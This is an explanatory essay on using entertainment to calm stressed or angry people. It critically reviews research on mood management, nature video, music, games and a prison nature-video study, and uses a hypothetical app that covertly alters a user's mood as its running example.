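# Calming people with entertainment, and the ethics of an AI that shapes a user's mood without consent

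## What mood, stress and threat mean here, and how media affect them

Mood management is the use of entertainment to change how a person feels. The psychologist Dolf Zillmann developed the best-known version of the idea in the 1980s to explain how people manage their own moods by choosing what to watch on television. Software now does much of the choosing on streaming services, music apps and short-video feeds, so a company can try to manage users' moods for them, with or without telling them. Here, calming content means films, music, games or clips chosen to lower a person's stress, sense of danger or risk of becoming violent.

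The software discussed here is a recommender system, which ranks or selects items for each user using data about that user and others. These systems commonly learn from engagement, meaning behaviour a platform can count, such as watch time, clicks, replies and return visits. Engagement does not measure mood, since an angry person watching street fights for forty minutes produces the same watch time as someone relaxing with forty minutes of otter videos.

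Later sections will return to this invented case. A media app infers from a user's smartwatch that he is agitated after an argument, and it fills his feed with comedy and animal clips without telling him. Here, "undisclosed mood influence" means choosing content to change a person's mood without telling them. The watch measures signals from his body, but the app can't learn from those signals what the argument was about or what he means to do next.

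### Mood, arousal and stress

A mood is a feeling state that lasts minutes to days and need not be about anything in particular. Anger at a brother is an emotion, since it has a target and pushes toward some act, while the sourness that lasts the rest of the evening is a mood. The encyclopedia article *Mood Effects and Media Exposure* makes the same distinction and describes a dispute about awareness. William Morris held that a mood can go unnoticed and still affect what a person thinks and does, while Robert Thayer held that there is no mood without awareness of it. If Morris is right, some users who are asked how they feel could not report the mood that an app is trying to change.

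Arousal is how activated the body is, and researchers measure it by signals such as heart rate and skin conductance. Arousal is not unpleasant in itself. Thayer separated energetic arousal (vigour, pep) from tense arousal (anxiety, fear), and a fast pulse can go with either.

Stress is the bodily and mental response to demands a person feels are hard to meet. Pisinger, in a German master's thesis on mood and television, summarises Lazarus and Folkman's account, in which stress arises when a person first judges a situation to be threatening and hard to solve, and then sees little chance of removing or avoiding it. The person can respond by dealing with the situation or by pushing it out of mind. Television makes the second response very easy because distraction is a button press away. Calming content therefore mostly changes a stressed person's response and leaves the cause, such as an unpaid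 bill, in place.

### Two meanings of "threat level"

"Threat level" can mean how endangered a person feels (felt threat) or how likely others think he is to harm someone (risk of violence). A promise that a system will "lower the threat level" could refer to either, and one can be high while the other is low. A woman hiding from a violent partner feels great danger but endangers nobody, while a man who has planned an attack for weeks may be calm.

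*Mood Effects and Media Exposure* describes a 1989 experiment in which Edgar O'Neal and Levi Taylor made men angry and let them choose programmes. Men who expected to have a chance to retaliate soon took an unusually strong interest in hostile and violent shows. Equally angry men who expected no such chance showed little interest in violence and wanted comedy. Knobloch-Westerwick and Alter (2006) proposed a similar explanation for differences between the sexes. They suggested that before a confrontation, men could sustain their aggression by choosing negative content, whereas women would tend to dispel the bad feeling. On both accounts, media choice depends on whether people expect a confrontation as well as on their anger, and a pulse reading does not directly measure that expectation.

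If the clips lower the heart rate of the man with the smartwatch, his arousal has fallen, and probably his stress has too. Whether he is also less likely to hit someone depends on whether agitation would have driven him to it. A man who lashes out when he feels cornered may well be less dangerous once he feels safer. But his risk also depends on things the clips can't change, such as his history of violence and whether he can reach a weapon or the other person. Other people's judgement of him can also change when they learn something new, even if he hasn't changed.

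Fear is useful to someone who really is in danger, so soothing content may also do harm by taking away a warning they needed.

### The four properties in mood management theory

Zillmann assumed that people arrange their surroundings so that bad moods end quickly and good moods last, and that they can do this without understanding their own motives. A person in a bad mood tries things largely at random until something brings relief. Remembering that relief makes him more likely to choose the same sort of thing next time. After enough repetitions, he develops a taste for comedy on bad days.

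The theory claims that content changes mood, and that people left alone choose content that improves their mood. Somebody building a system that chooses content for them needs the first claim much more than the second.

A media message affects mood through four properties. *Task demand and mood repair* (Bowman and Tamborini, 2012) describes them using the technical names given here in brackets.

- How exciting the message is (arousal regulation). Exciting content breaks up boredom and tends to keep an already agitated person agitated. Quiet content does the reverse.
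- How absorbing it is (intervention potential). A message that takes up a person's attention stops him from going over the event that upset him.
- How close its subject is to his trouble (behavioural affinity). Bowman and Tamborini imagine someone fresh from a domestic dispute: a violent boxing match is close to his state, a romantic comedy fairly distant. (Many romantic comedies contain a lovers' quarrel, so a genre label is a poor guide even here.)
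- How pleasant it is (hedonic valence). Pleasant content interrupts a bad mood better than unpleasant content.

The properties interact, and a programme's closeness to the viewer's situation can cancel the calming effect of absorption. In an experiment that Bryant and Zillmann published in 1977, which Pisinger describes, a rude experimenter provoked the participants. Six groups then each watched ten minutes of a different kind of programme, including nature films, quiz shows, and sport with and without aggression. Afterwards everyone played a game that gave them a chance to be verbally aggressive. The researchers measured physiological arousal at several points during the experiment. Absorbing programmes reduced the anger. Aggressive ones did not lower arousal because they resembled the provocation, although the same material can distract a bored person very well.

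Absorption also helps only up to a point. Bowman and Tamborini spent twenty minutes making 172 participants either bored, by having them thread metal washers on a string, or stressed, by giving them logic puzzles that were too hard. The participants then spent two or three minutes with a flight simulator, either watching it fly itself or using some or all of the controls. More control gave more relief from both boredom and stress, until the demands became too great and reduced the relief. The participants were students and the play was very short, so the study is evidence about how absorption works, but weak evidence about the effects of an evening of gaming.

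Studies outside the laboratory roughly agree with the laboratory findings. Rena Repetti observed air-traffic controllers at home and found that after highly stressful shifts they tried to watch television to calm down. According to *Mood Effects and Media Exposure*, family life stayed fairly tranquil when they could watch, and friction tended to grow into open conflict when they could not. Television may not be the cause, because a household that leaves a tired parent alone with it may be more peaceful anyway. In a separate study, Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi used beepers to ask people at random moments what they were doing and how they felt. They found that television made viewers less agitated but no happier, more cheerful or more sociable. A system can therefore calm people without improving their mood.

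### What stressed and angry people choose

The standard evidence for the claim about choice is Bryant and Zillmann's 1984 experiment. They gave students either monotonous work, to bore them, or tasks under time pressure, to stress them. Then they pretended that something had broken down and left each student alone for 15 minutes in a waiting room with a television. It offered three exciting programmes and three relaxing ones. The students did not know that these were recordings the researchers had already rated for how arousing they were, or that the researchers were logging how long they watched each one. Bowman and Tamborini list the exciting programmes as football highlights, an action-adventure show and a game show, and the relaxing ones as a travel documentary, an orchestra concert and a nature programme.

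Bored students chose the exciting programmes, but accounts of the stressed students conflict. *Mood Effects and Media Exposure*, Bowman and Tamborini, and Pisinger all report that they preferred relaxing programmes, while other summaries of the same experiment report that they divided their time about evenly between the two kinds. An even split would still lean the way Zillmann predicted, because the stressed students would have spent a larger share of their time on relaxing television than the bored students did. It would be a much weaker result, though, because it would mean that stressed people do not seek out calm programmes and only lack the bored person's aversion to them. Until someone settles the point from the original figures, the experiment is safe evidence of what bored people choose, but its evidence about stressed people is shaky.

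Anger is a further problem for the theory and for the app. In *The Effect of Affective States on Selective Exposure to Televised Entertainment Fare*, Zillmann, Hezel and Medoff put people in a negative, neutral or positive state and then let them watch a situation comedy, a game show, an action drama or nothing. Those in a negative state avoided the comedy for the whole ten minutes, which the researchers had not expected. *Selective Exposure To Televised Comedy Programs* (1982) tested one possible explanation, that much comedy relies on insult and ridicule, and annoyed people avoid whatever might annoy them again. Pisinger reports a follow-up consistent with this, in which provoked participants avoided hostile comedy while frustrated participants preferred it.

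This applies to the man with the smartwatch, who has just had an argument and whose app is sending him comedy. If the clips are roasts and pranks, they may be what people in his state avoid. Animal clips seem a better choice on all four properties, provided they are absorbing enough to hold his attention.

The broadest challenge to the claim about choice is recent. Gong, Huskey and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally modeling mood management theory*, started from the plots of 42,306 films and ended with 56 one-sentence summaries that varied in pleasantness and arousal. Students chose between pairs of them as fast as they could. The researchers assumed that each film's value to a chooser is a weighted sum:

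value = (weight on arousal × arousal) + (weight on pleasantness × pleasantness)

The bigger the gap in value between two films, the faster and more consistently people should pick the better one, so researchers can use choices and reaction times to estimate how much weight people give to pleasantness and arousal. If Zillmann is right, people should prefer pleasant films, especially when they are in a bad mood, and overexcited people should avoid arousing ones. In all three experiments, people preferred unpleasant, high-arousal films, and their mood did not affect their choices as the theory predicts. The researchers used images to induce the mood in two of the experiments.

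This result undercuts the idea that a recommender system can learn to calm people just by copying what they choose, but it is narrow. Nobody watched anything, and a grim sentence often describes a good film. The result also doesn't contradict the claim about effects, because a nature film could calm a person who would never have picked it.

Zillmann himself allowed for exceptions. People who had lost a lover preferred sad love songs to happy ones. Lonely old people preferred documentaries about unhappy old people, perhaps because they hoped to learn how others cope. Each exception makes sense given the person's circumstances, and *Mood Effects and Media Exposure* concedes that prediction is much harder without knowing them. An app that takes a pulse reading usually doesn't know the person's circumstances.

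### Excitation transfer

Gripping content carries a further risk, which Zillmann described in the 1970s, before he worked on mood management, and called excitation transfer. When an event raises a person's arousal, the body takes a while to settle afterwards. If something else happens before it does, the person attributes all of his arousal to the new event and responds more strongly than he otherwise would. The two emotions need not be related. Leftover fear can intensify relief, for example, and leftover excitement can intensify anger. The two main conditions are that some of the old arousal remains when the new event occurs and that the person fails to recognise where it came from.

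In a 1971 study, Zillmann found that an aggressive film raised aggressive behaviour more than a non-aggressive film did, and that an erotic film raised it most. Arousal carried over from the film would explain that order, but imitation of screen violence would not.

Suppose the app had sent the man a car chase instead of animals. The chase absorbs him, and for ten minutes he forgets the argument. Then he gets a message from the person he argued with. His heart is still beating fast from the chase, and the message makes him angrier than it would have on its own. Because a clip can distract him and still leave him easier to anger, a designer has to judge how absorbing it is separately from how exciting it is. Zillmann estimated that the heightened second emotion lasts only a few minutes, so much depends on what reaches the man just after the clip ends.

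## Choosing content that lowers stress

Mood management theory predicts that quiet, pleasant and absorbing content calms people if its subject is unrelated to their troubles. To test this, researchers usually put volunteers under stress in a laboratory, give some a few minutes of video or music and the others something else, and compare how quickly the two groups calm down. They ask the volunteers how they feel and measure heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) or cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress.

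Most of these studies report a standardised effect size called d:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, which reflect how much people differ from one another. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If a video lowers stress by d = 0.5, the average viewer ends up calmer than about 69% of the comparison group. At d = 0.2, the figure is 58%, close to the 50% expected from a video with no effect.

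### Nature video

Three experiments published in 2026 tested whether scenery lowers stress, as one would expect of something pleasant, quiet and unrelated to most people's problems. Their results differed, largely because they compared scenery with different things.

In *How virtual urban green spaces influence stress and risk-taking*, Dorri Sedeh, Kosonogov and colleagues (2026) used the threat of electric shock to stress 66 students. Each student first helped set a shock level they found very unpleasant. A red square then appeared on a screen at irregular intervals, and a shock followed it half the time. After two sessions of this, the students put on a virtual reality headset and spent five minutes watching a walk through a city park, a walk beside a busy highway, or a white cross on a black screen. Each student went through the procedure three times, once with each video, in varying order.

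On a nine-point scale, people reported less stress after the park video than after the black screen (d = 0.50), and much less than after the highway video (d = 1.01). These effect sizes divide the average difference between videos by how much that difference varied from person to person, so they aren't directly comparable with results from experiments that use separate groups. Heart rate and skin conductance were about a third of a standard deviation lower during the park walk than during the highway walk, but neither differed significantly between the park and the black screen. The videos also made no difference to how cautiously people played a gambling task in which they pumped up a virtual balloon for money and lost the money if the balloon burst.

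Steininger, Nitschke and colleagues (2026), in *Brief virtual nature exposure and acute stress*, used a harsher test and an ordinary computer monitor. Their 164 healthy adults put a hand in water at about 2 °C five times, for up to 90 seconds each time. In between, they counted backwards in steps of 17 while someone in a white coat criticised their mistakes, and they believed a camera was recording their faces. One group watched ten minutes of a lakeside landscape, with the sounds of birds and water, before the test, and another watched it afterwards. Two more groups watched an animated office with a humming computer, one before the test and one after.

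The researchers predicted that nature would reduce the overall stress response, soften the first reaction, speed up recovery, make the test look less daunting and reduce brooding afterwards. Self-reports, cortisol and heart rate supported none of these predictions. In the only significant difference in overall stress, people who watched the lake after the test reported more stress than people who watched the office (d = 0.55), contrary to the prediction. With 16 comparisons, one result like that could easily be chance, and Steininger and colleagues treat it that way.

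The researchers call their evidence inconclusive, which is a weaker claim than saying that nature video does nothing. They had decided to treat any effect smaller than 0.2 in either direction as negligible. To show that the effect was negligible, they needed to rule out anything larger, and 164 people were too few for that. An effect of 0.2 would be about half a point on their questionnaire, while the stress test itself raised scores by about 2.5 points. There is no agreement on whether a half-point benefit is worthwhile. It might be if a platform gave it to millions of people, but it might not be for someone who is seriously ill.

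At the end of the session, participants watched 90 seconds of their video again and rated it. They rated the lake as far more restorative than the office (d = 2.28, a very large effect), and those who had watched the lake after the test thought it had helped them recover (d = 0.72). These ratings did not correlate with the stress they had shown at the time. So when users tell an app that a video helped them relax, they may be reporting what they believe about that kind of scene rather than a change in their stress.

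Few experiments check whether a benefit lasts. Wooller, Rogerson and colleagues (2018), in *Can Simulated Green Exercise Improve Recovery From Acute Mental Stress?*, measured mood again after ten minutes. They gave 50 people a stressful maths and spelling test and divided them into five groups of ten. For five minutes, one group rested on an exercise bike, one pedalled in front of a grey screen, and three pedalled with forest video, birdsong or both. The nature groups improved most and kept the gain for ten minutes. But they had finished the test in a worse mood, scoring 171 to 181 (higher is worse) against 157 for the grey-screen group, so they had more room to improve. At the ten-minute check, all four pedalling groups were within six points of one another and the resting group was more than 20 points worse, so much of the benefit may have come from the exercise.

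### What the comparison group watches

Trammell, Kim and Tian (2026), in *Chronic nature exposure does not moderate affective and attentional effects*, show how much a nature video's apparent benefit depends on what it is compared with. They showed each of 456 American adults one of three five-minute videos online: a walk around the Plitvice Lakes in Croatia, a walk through New York, or a silent film of geometric patterns. The researchers did not induce stress beforehand. On a scale of bad feelings from 10 to 50, scores fell by 1.0 point after the lakes, 1.3 after the patterns and less than 0.2 after New York. Answers to a single question about stress did not differ significantly between any two videos.

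Trammell and colleagues found that looking at nature left people in a better mood than looking at New York, but not a better mood than looking at patterns. Whether nature appeared to improve mood therefore depended on the comparison. They suspect that people respond to anything pleasant to look at, whether or not it shows nature.

City video makes nature video look more calming by comparison because traffic can be stressful in itself, and Steininger and colleagues avoided it for that reason. A blank screen leaves people alone with their thoughts, but it also lets the body settle, which may be why it did about as well as the park on heart rate. A media app most needs a comparison with whatever the person would have watched anyway, but none of these three experiments let anyone choose. A lake may well calm the man with the smartwatch more than a car chase would, but these experiments don't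 show whether it would calm him more than his favourite sitcom or turning off the phone.

### Virtual reality

Natural scenery might lower stress more in a virtual reality headset than on a flat screen, because the headset shuts out the room. *The effect of simulated natural environments in virtual reality and 2D video* (Suseno and Hastjarjo, 2023) describes an experiment in which 53 anxious Indonesian students were asked to sing in front of strangers, then spent about three and a half minutes viewing a landscape of waterfalls and trees in one of the two formats. The headset group could move around, and a fan blew on them to imitate wind. On an anxiety scale from 20 to 80, the headset group fell from 45.5 to 31.5 and the screen group from 48.5 to 35.3. The two groups did not differ significantly before or after.

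Everyone in that experiment had also just stopped singing, and no group sat quietly for comparison, so the drop in anxiety could come mostly from relief. Other comparisons of headsets and screens are also mixed. According to Steininger and colleagues, some found an advantage for immersive nature after acute stress and others found none. A headset may suit someone stuck in a hospital bed who wants to feel elsewhere, but this evidence doesn't justify buying one in the belief that it calms people better than a screen.

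### Music

Many more trials have tested music, and the meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies) disagree. De Witte and colleagues pooled 104 randomised trials of music-based treatments. *Music listening and stress recovery in healthy individuals* (Adiasto, Beckers and colleagues, 2022) reports their effect sizes as d = 0.38 for bodily measures and 0.545 for psychological ones. *A scoping review of music-based digital therapeutics for stress, anxiety, and depression* (2026) cites effect sizes from 61 trials with 3,188 people, d = 0.46 for heart rate and 0.34 for blood pressure. These appear to be the bodily half of de Witte's meta-analysis, so they add no separate support.

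Many of the 104 trials took place in hospitals or clinics, and some tested music therapy, in which a trained therapist may have the patient play or compose. Adiasto and colleagues studied whether simply listening to music helps healthy people recover from stress. They found 14 experiments, with 706 participants, that exposed people to a laboratory stressor and then to either music or a control such as silence. The average effect was g = 0.15 (g is d corrected for small samples), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.52, so the data fit anything from a small harm to a medium benefit.

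For a consumer app, the smaller estimate is the better guide because the app's users mostly resemble the people in those 14 experiments. But laboratory studies may underestimate music's effect because the stress ends before the music starts. Heart rate and blood pressure then fall on their own within an hour, so music can add little. A patient waiting for surgery, by contrast, is still under threat while listening.

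One older trial fits this explanation. *The effect of background music on stress in the operating surgeon*, a review, describes how Allen and a colleague gave 50 male surgeons a stressful mental arithmetic task in a laboratory in 1994. The surgeons' skin conductance, heart rate and blood pressure reacted least when they worked to music they had picked themselves, more when the investigators played Pachelbel's Canon, and most with no music.

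Adiasto and colleagues also saw a larger average effect for music that listeners chose (0.34) than for music that experimenters chose (0.03), although neither figure was statistically significant. Choosing may restore a sense of control, and people may know what works for them. This is a problem for recommender systems, because they choose for the user. In one study, participants picked from a list that the experimenters had drawn up, and the effect was 0.38. A short menu of calm options might therefore keep some of the benefit of choice, but this is only one study, and an app that rearranges a feed without telling the user offers no such menu.

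The evidence for the usual advice about relaxing music is weaker than one might expect. Classical music had an average effect of 0.43, just short of statistical significance, while pop, jazz and heavy metal were each tested in only one study. There was no clear pattern by tempo. Music at 80 beats per minute or slower had an effect of 0.08, and music at 81 to 100 had an effect of 0.50, with a huge margin of error. Listening times ranged from 2 to 45 minutes, and longer listening didn't help either.

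### When people feel calmer than their bodies suggest

The shock experiment and the music trials both show larger effects on how people say they feel than on physical measurements. In some of the studies that Adiasto and colleagues reviewed, the two moved in opposite directions. Radstaak and colleagues harassed 123 people during an arithmetic task, then played some of them relaxing or happy music. The listeners felt more cheerful than people who sat in silence or heard other audio, but their systolic blood pressure stayed higher. Koelsch and colleagues gave 143 people a breath of air rich in carbon dioxide, which triggers a physical stress response. Music improved their mood, but their cortisol rose more than it did without music. An earlier study of 17 people had found that cortisol fell faster with music by Enya, Vangelis and Yanni. *How does art impact pain and stress?* (2026) reports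 that people tolerated more pain with music than with visual art, though neither affected measures of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating.

There are several plausible explanations for this. The least worrying is that pleasure is also arousing. Someone who enjoys a song or looks eagerly around a virtual waterfall may sweat more while feeling less anxious. In both of Suseno and Hastjarjo's groups, average skin conductance kept rising as reported anxiety fell. If pleasure explains the rise, both measures are accurate, and the person feels better without being physically calmer.

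The timing of measurements also matters, because a researcher who takes one reading each of heart rate, reported stress and cortisol may be comparing different moments. Dorri Sedeh and colleagues recorded heart rate during the videos but asked about stress afterwards. Cortisol responds even more slowly, and peaked some 20 to 25 minutes after the start of Steininger and colleagues' test.

People may simply have said what they thought they ought to feel. Everyone in the shock experiment saw the park, the highway and the black screen in turn, and could easily guess which was supposed to relax them.

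The small sample may also explain some of the gap. The heart-rate difference between the park and the black screen was d = 0.20. A study in which everyone sees both videos would need roughly 200 people to detect an effect of that size reliably, and this one had 66, so the non-significant result doesn't show that there was no effect.

Steininger and colleagues' results need a separate explanation, because neither participants' reports during the experiment nor their physical measurements showed a benefit. The glowing ratings people gave later conflicted with those reports. Asking users how they feel at the time therefore measures something different from asking them at the end of the week, and the later answers are probably more influenced by their beliefs about what is relaxing.

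Designers also can't rely on a watch's heart rate readings alone to choose clips. An app that did so would have rated the park clip and a black screen about the same, even though people preferred how they felt after the park clip.

### Casual games

Games are hard to classify as calming or not, because people can recover from stress in more than one way. Psychologists who study recovery from work distinguish four: detachment (no longer thinking about the problem), relaxation (a pleasant state of low arousal), mastery (the sense of being good at something), and control (the sense of deciding for oneself what to do).

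Games seem to help people feel mastery and control, but not relaxation. *Intellectual Television Harms Relaxation, Games Help Us Detach?* (Grady, Ellithorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2011 experiment in which people did a work task and then played a video game, watched a recording of the game, watched an animated clip or did nothing. The players felt less relaxed than the people who did nothing, but had more sense of mastery and control than the people who watched either video.

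Grady and colleagues analysed diaries in which American students and other adults recalled what media they had used at bedtime and how they felt. People who played games reported more detachment, but there was no such link for television or social media. This is a correlation, and people who detach easily may be more inclined to play. Still, the result agrees with the flight-simulator experiment in the previous section, where taking some of the controls helped more than watching.

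Virtual reality games also reduced stress more than ordinary videos did in a 2024 study by Kosa and Johnson-Glenberg, which Grady and colleagues cite. The games were interactive and immersive and the videos were neither, so the comparison can't show which quality helped. Interactivity seems more likely, given the weak results for passively viewing scenery in a headset.

### Comedy, animal clips and scrolling

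The evidence that comedy and animal clips lower stress is mostly indirect. Grady and colleagues cite survey research in which viewers found comedies intellectually and emotionally undemanding, which should suit a tired person. But in the older experiments, people in a bad mood avoided comedy, perhaps because of its insults. Animal clips don't have that problem. If Trammell and colleagues are right that pleasantness matters more than natural content, animal clips should work about as well as nature scenes. However, that inference rests on a film of geometric shapes, after which viewers' bad feelings fell by about one point on a 40-point range. This is enough to justify a trial of animal clips, but too little to promise anyone a result.

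Scrolling through short videos is even harder to assess because the content can be anything. The closest experiment is about social media in general. Grady and colleagues report that Johnshoy and colleagues (2020) linked social media use after a stressful event to lower heart rate and cortisol, and found no such link for reading a magazine. But ten minutes of scrolling might include a lake, a car crash and a couple shouting at each other, and the couple may be especially bad for the man with the smartwatch to see. An average effect for scrolling would be a poor guide to how his own feed affects him.

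### Absorbing content and calming content

More engaging content may also be more calming, which would be convenient for platforms. Adiasto and colleagues cite several studies in which heart rate, blood pressure and cortisol took longer to recover in people who kept brooding on a stress task. Content that interrupts the brooding should therefore speed recovery.

The scenery in Steininger and colleagues' experiment may have been too dull to take people's minds off the test. People who watched the lake afterwards reported about as many negative thoughts about the test as people who watched the office (d = 0.02), even though the researchers had told them to imagine being there.

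But content that holds attention can also raise arousal or demand effort. The 2011 game held people's attention more than doing nothing did, but relaxed them less. In Grady and colleagues' diaries, intellectually demanding media was associated with less relaxation, but emotionally demanding media was not. So a sad film may relax a tired person more than an intellectually demanding film would. A designer who sorted content only from light to heavy would miss this difference. Exciting content, such as a thriller, also risks excitation transfer.

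Up to a point, more absorbing content should calm people better, as long as it isn't very exciting or difficult. A system designed only to raise watch time would not screen out content that is. An easy puzzle game may be the better choice for someone who can't stop thinking about an argument, while quiet, self-chosen music seems more sensible for someone who is already distracted but physically tense. None of these experiments tested that kind of matching, so it is only a reasonable starting guess.

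### Lost sleep and guilt

Laboratory sessions end after a few minutes, but people at home often use media to recover late in the evening and keep going if they enjoy it. Grady and colleagues cite work by Ellithorpe and colleagues (2024) in which this extra time delayed sleep. They also suspect that light from the screen interferes with sleep. A clip that helps for ten minutes could easily do more harm than good if it leads to another hour of viewing, and none of the experiments above followed people into the next day.

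Some people also feel bad about having watched at all. In *The guilty couch potato*, Reinecke, Hartmann and Eden (2014) surveyed 471 people about how drained they had felt after work or school the previous day and what they had watched or played. In their statistical model, drained people were more likely to see their viewing or gaming as procrastination, which went with guilt, and guilt went with poorer recovery. Mainz University's *Using media as a stress reducer after a tough day at work* (2014) calls this a paradox, because the people who most needed the rest got less of it.

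The survey can't show that guilt spoiled the recovery. As the British Psychological Society pointed out in its digest of the study, poor recovery could have caused the guilt. Someone who doesn't feel refreshed after an evening of television may conclude that he wasted it and feel guilty. Grady and colleagues again found that guilt went with poorer recovery on several of their measures, which makes the link more credible but doesn't establish its direction.

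If guilt does come first, the remedy may involve how people watch as well as what they watch. People feel guilty when viewing displaces something they think they should be doing, so a ten-minute session with a clear end is less likely to cause guilt than a feed that automatically starts the next clip. An app that keeps a drained user watching because he seems to need calming could make him feel guilty too.

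The table compares the content types using the evidence above. Comparison conditions differ too much across rows to rank the types by effect size.

| Content | Best evidence | Size of effect | Length of effect | Known ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature video | Steininger and colleagues, 164 adults, lake against office; Dorri Sedeh and colleagues, 66 students, park against highway or black screen | No significant benefit over the office; reported stress 0.50 lower than after the black screen, with no clear bodily difference | Measured straight after 5 minutes in the shock experiment; 10 minutes in Wooller and colleagues, where people also cycled | Looks best beside stressful city video; people praise it even when their stress has not fallen faster |
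| Music | De Witte and colleagues, 104 trials, many medical; Adiasto and colleagues, 14 experiments with healthy adults | 0.38 bodily and 0.55 psychological in the first; 0.15, not significant, in the second | Mostly short-term, after 2 to 45 minutes of listening | Music that someone else picks may do little; blood pressure can stay up while mood improves |
| Comedy and animal clips | Indirect, from older mood experiments and from Trammell and colleagues on pleasant patterns | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Hostile jokes may put off angry people; dull clips leave room for brooding |
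| Casual games | A 2011 experiment and bedtime diaries, both in Grady and colleagues | Direction only: more detachment, mastery and control, less relaxation than doing nothing | No reliable figure | Hard games add demands; late play can cut into sleep |
| Virtual reality | Suseno and Hastjarjo, 53 students, headset against flat screen | No significant advantage for the headset | Measured straight after about 3.5 minutes | Skin conductance may keep rising; without a resting group, relief can pass for a benefit |
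| Scrolling short videos | Indirect, from a 2020 study of social media use after stress, in Grady and colleagues | Direction only: lower heart rate and cortisol | No reliable figure | No natural end; an upsetting clip can come next; lost sleep and guilt |

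## Using video to calm people at risk of violence

None of the laboratory trials of nature video tested whether calmer viewers were less likely to hurt anyone. Researchers have studied this in prisons and psychiatric wards, where staff already record violence. A study at Snake River Correctional Institution in Oregon drew wide attention for reporting 26% fewer violent incidents among prisoners who could watch nature videos, but its published figures are much weaker evidence than that number suggests.

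### The Snake River study

*Impacts of nature imagery on people in severely nature-deprived environments* (Nadkarni, Hasbach and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in one of the prison's solitary-confinement blocks. The block had 24 single cells on each of its two sides, and the same officers worked on both. The men spent up to 23 hours a day in their cells and exercised alone. For a year from April 2013, men on one side could watch a nature video on the wall of their exercise room for 45 minutes, up to five times a week. They could choose from 38 videos of oceans, forests, aquariums and similar scenes, or choose no video. The Los Angeles Times' *Researchers figure out how to calm inmates in solitary confinement* reports that men on the other side had an identical room without videos.

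Officers also offered extra time in the video room to men who seemed agitated. Patricia Hasbach, one of the researchers, said in Popular Science's *Nature Videos Make Prisoners Less Violent* that officers could step in when they saw a man pacing, rocking or yelling, before he became violent. This resembles the app that sends clips to the man with the smartwatch, except that the officer tells the prisoner what he is offering. The offer also gets a man out of his cell and shows him that someone has noticed his distress, so the video may not be the cause of any benefit.

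The researchers measured violence by counting disciplinary referrals, the reports staff write when they believe a prisoner has broken a rule. They compared the year with the videos to the year before.

| Side of the block | Referrals, year before | Referrals, video year | Prisoner-days, before and during | Referrals per 1,000 days, before and during | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No videos | 38 | 47 | 7,450 and 7,934 | 5.1 and 5.9 | +16.1% |
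| Videos offered | 51 | 47 | 7,879 and 8,037 | 6.5 and 5.8 | −9.7% |

The 26% is the gap between the 16.1% rise on one side and the 9.7% fall on the other. Each side had 47 referrals in the video year, and their rates differed by about 1%, so the *Los Angeles Times* was wrong to take the figure to mean that men who watched the videos were 26% less likely to be disciplined for violence than men who didn't.

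Most of the gap comes from the rise on the side without videos. If the video side would otherwise have had the same rise, the videos prevented it. But the video side may have had an unusually bad year beforehand and the other side an unusually good one, with both then returning to the block's normal rate.

The published counts allow a rough check of how much chance could explain, although Nadkarni and colleagues did not report this calculation. It divides the change on the video side by the change on the other side:

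(5.85 ÷ 6.47) ÷ (5.92 ÷ 5.10) ≈ 0.90 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 0.78

On this measure, the video side had about 22% fewer referrals than it would have had if it had followed the other side's trend. To estimate the uncertainty, suppose that referrals are independent Poisson counts, meaning that they occur at random and one does not make another more likely. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is then:

√(1/38 + 1/47 + 1/51 + 1/47) ≈ 0.30

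This gives a 95% interval from about 0.43 to 1.39, so the data fit anything from a 57% reduction to a 39% increase. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because one man can receive several referrals in a bad week. Under the same assumptions, a study would need roughly 500 referrals in each of the four counts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 22% reduction. This block had about a tenth of that number in a year.

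Nadkarni and colleagues reported statistically significant changes on both sides, but they give one chi-square statistic as −2.71, and a chi-square can't be negative because it is a sum of squares. Under the Poisson assumption, neither side's change is distinguishable from chance.

There are other reasons for caution. The men were not randomly assigned to the two sides, although the sides had about the same risk scores in a model based on prison records. Many of the men were also different in the second year, as 252 men passed through the 48 cells. The referrals covered disrespect, such as shouting at staff, as well as assault. Officers knew which side had the videos, and an officer who believed the videos worked might have let more shouting there go unreported.

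Only 14 men on the video side completed the survey. Six of them (43%) said they felt calmer and less irritable after watching. More than 80% said the videos made their time easier, and one man said they made it harder. Staff were more enthusiastic. All six who gave interviews said they had seen less violent behaviour, although recorded referrals on that side had fallen only from 51 to 47.

The men may not have watched much, either. Staff logged video choices for six months, and the researchers matched 181 viewings to particular videos. That is about one viewing a day for the whole side, or one per cell every three weeks. The log may be incomplete, but if it is roughly right, a large effect on violence would be surprising unless the videos mainly helped a few keen viewers or reached men when they were most agitated.

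### Nature, novelty or choice

Daniel Mears, a criminologist at Florida State University, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the videos probably do calm prisoners, but that any free choice probably would too, such as reading a book, sitting in a weight room with music, or standing outside the cell door for a few minutes. People in solitary have almost no options, so having one may be calming in itself. This is plausible, and Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the freedom to choose a video may have influenced their results. They had no comparison group of men who were offered a different choice.

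The study also lacked a group that watched other kinds of video. Marc Berman, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, said in Scientific American's *Nature Videos Help to Calm Inmates in Solitary Confinement* that this rules out definitive conclusions about nature's effect. Nadkarni and colleagues reply that earlier research had already documented the calming effects of nature, that security and staffing limits allowed only one treatment, and that it made sense to look for any effect before comparing types of video. They add that the men specifically mentioned nature in interviews.

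The staffing constraint is a good excuse, but the evidence is still missing. The appeal to earlier research is weaker, because in laboratory trials the apparent benefit of nature videos depended heavily on what the comparison group watched. A man who has seen only nature videos can say that he liked the ocean, but he can't say whether a football match would have calmed him just as much.

The researchers have a better answer to the worry that the men were responding to novelty and attention. Their study lasted a year, and they cite a review which found that novelty effects nearly disappear after eight weeks. However, that review covered research on instructional media, and novelty may last longer for someone who spends 23 hours a day in a bare cell. The answer also doesn't address Mears's objection, because a choice can still matter after it is no longer new.

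In a later study by Nadkarni and others, described by the University of Utah, 71 men in the Salt Lake County Jail saw and heard three-minute clips of forests, mountains, oceans and streams. They reported less stress afterwards, and their cortisol and skin response also indicated less stress. Some responded more strongly to sounds than to pictures, so a screen may not always be necessary. The study supports the idea that nature clips can calm prisoners briefly, but it doesn't show that they reduce violence or work better than other clips.

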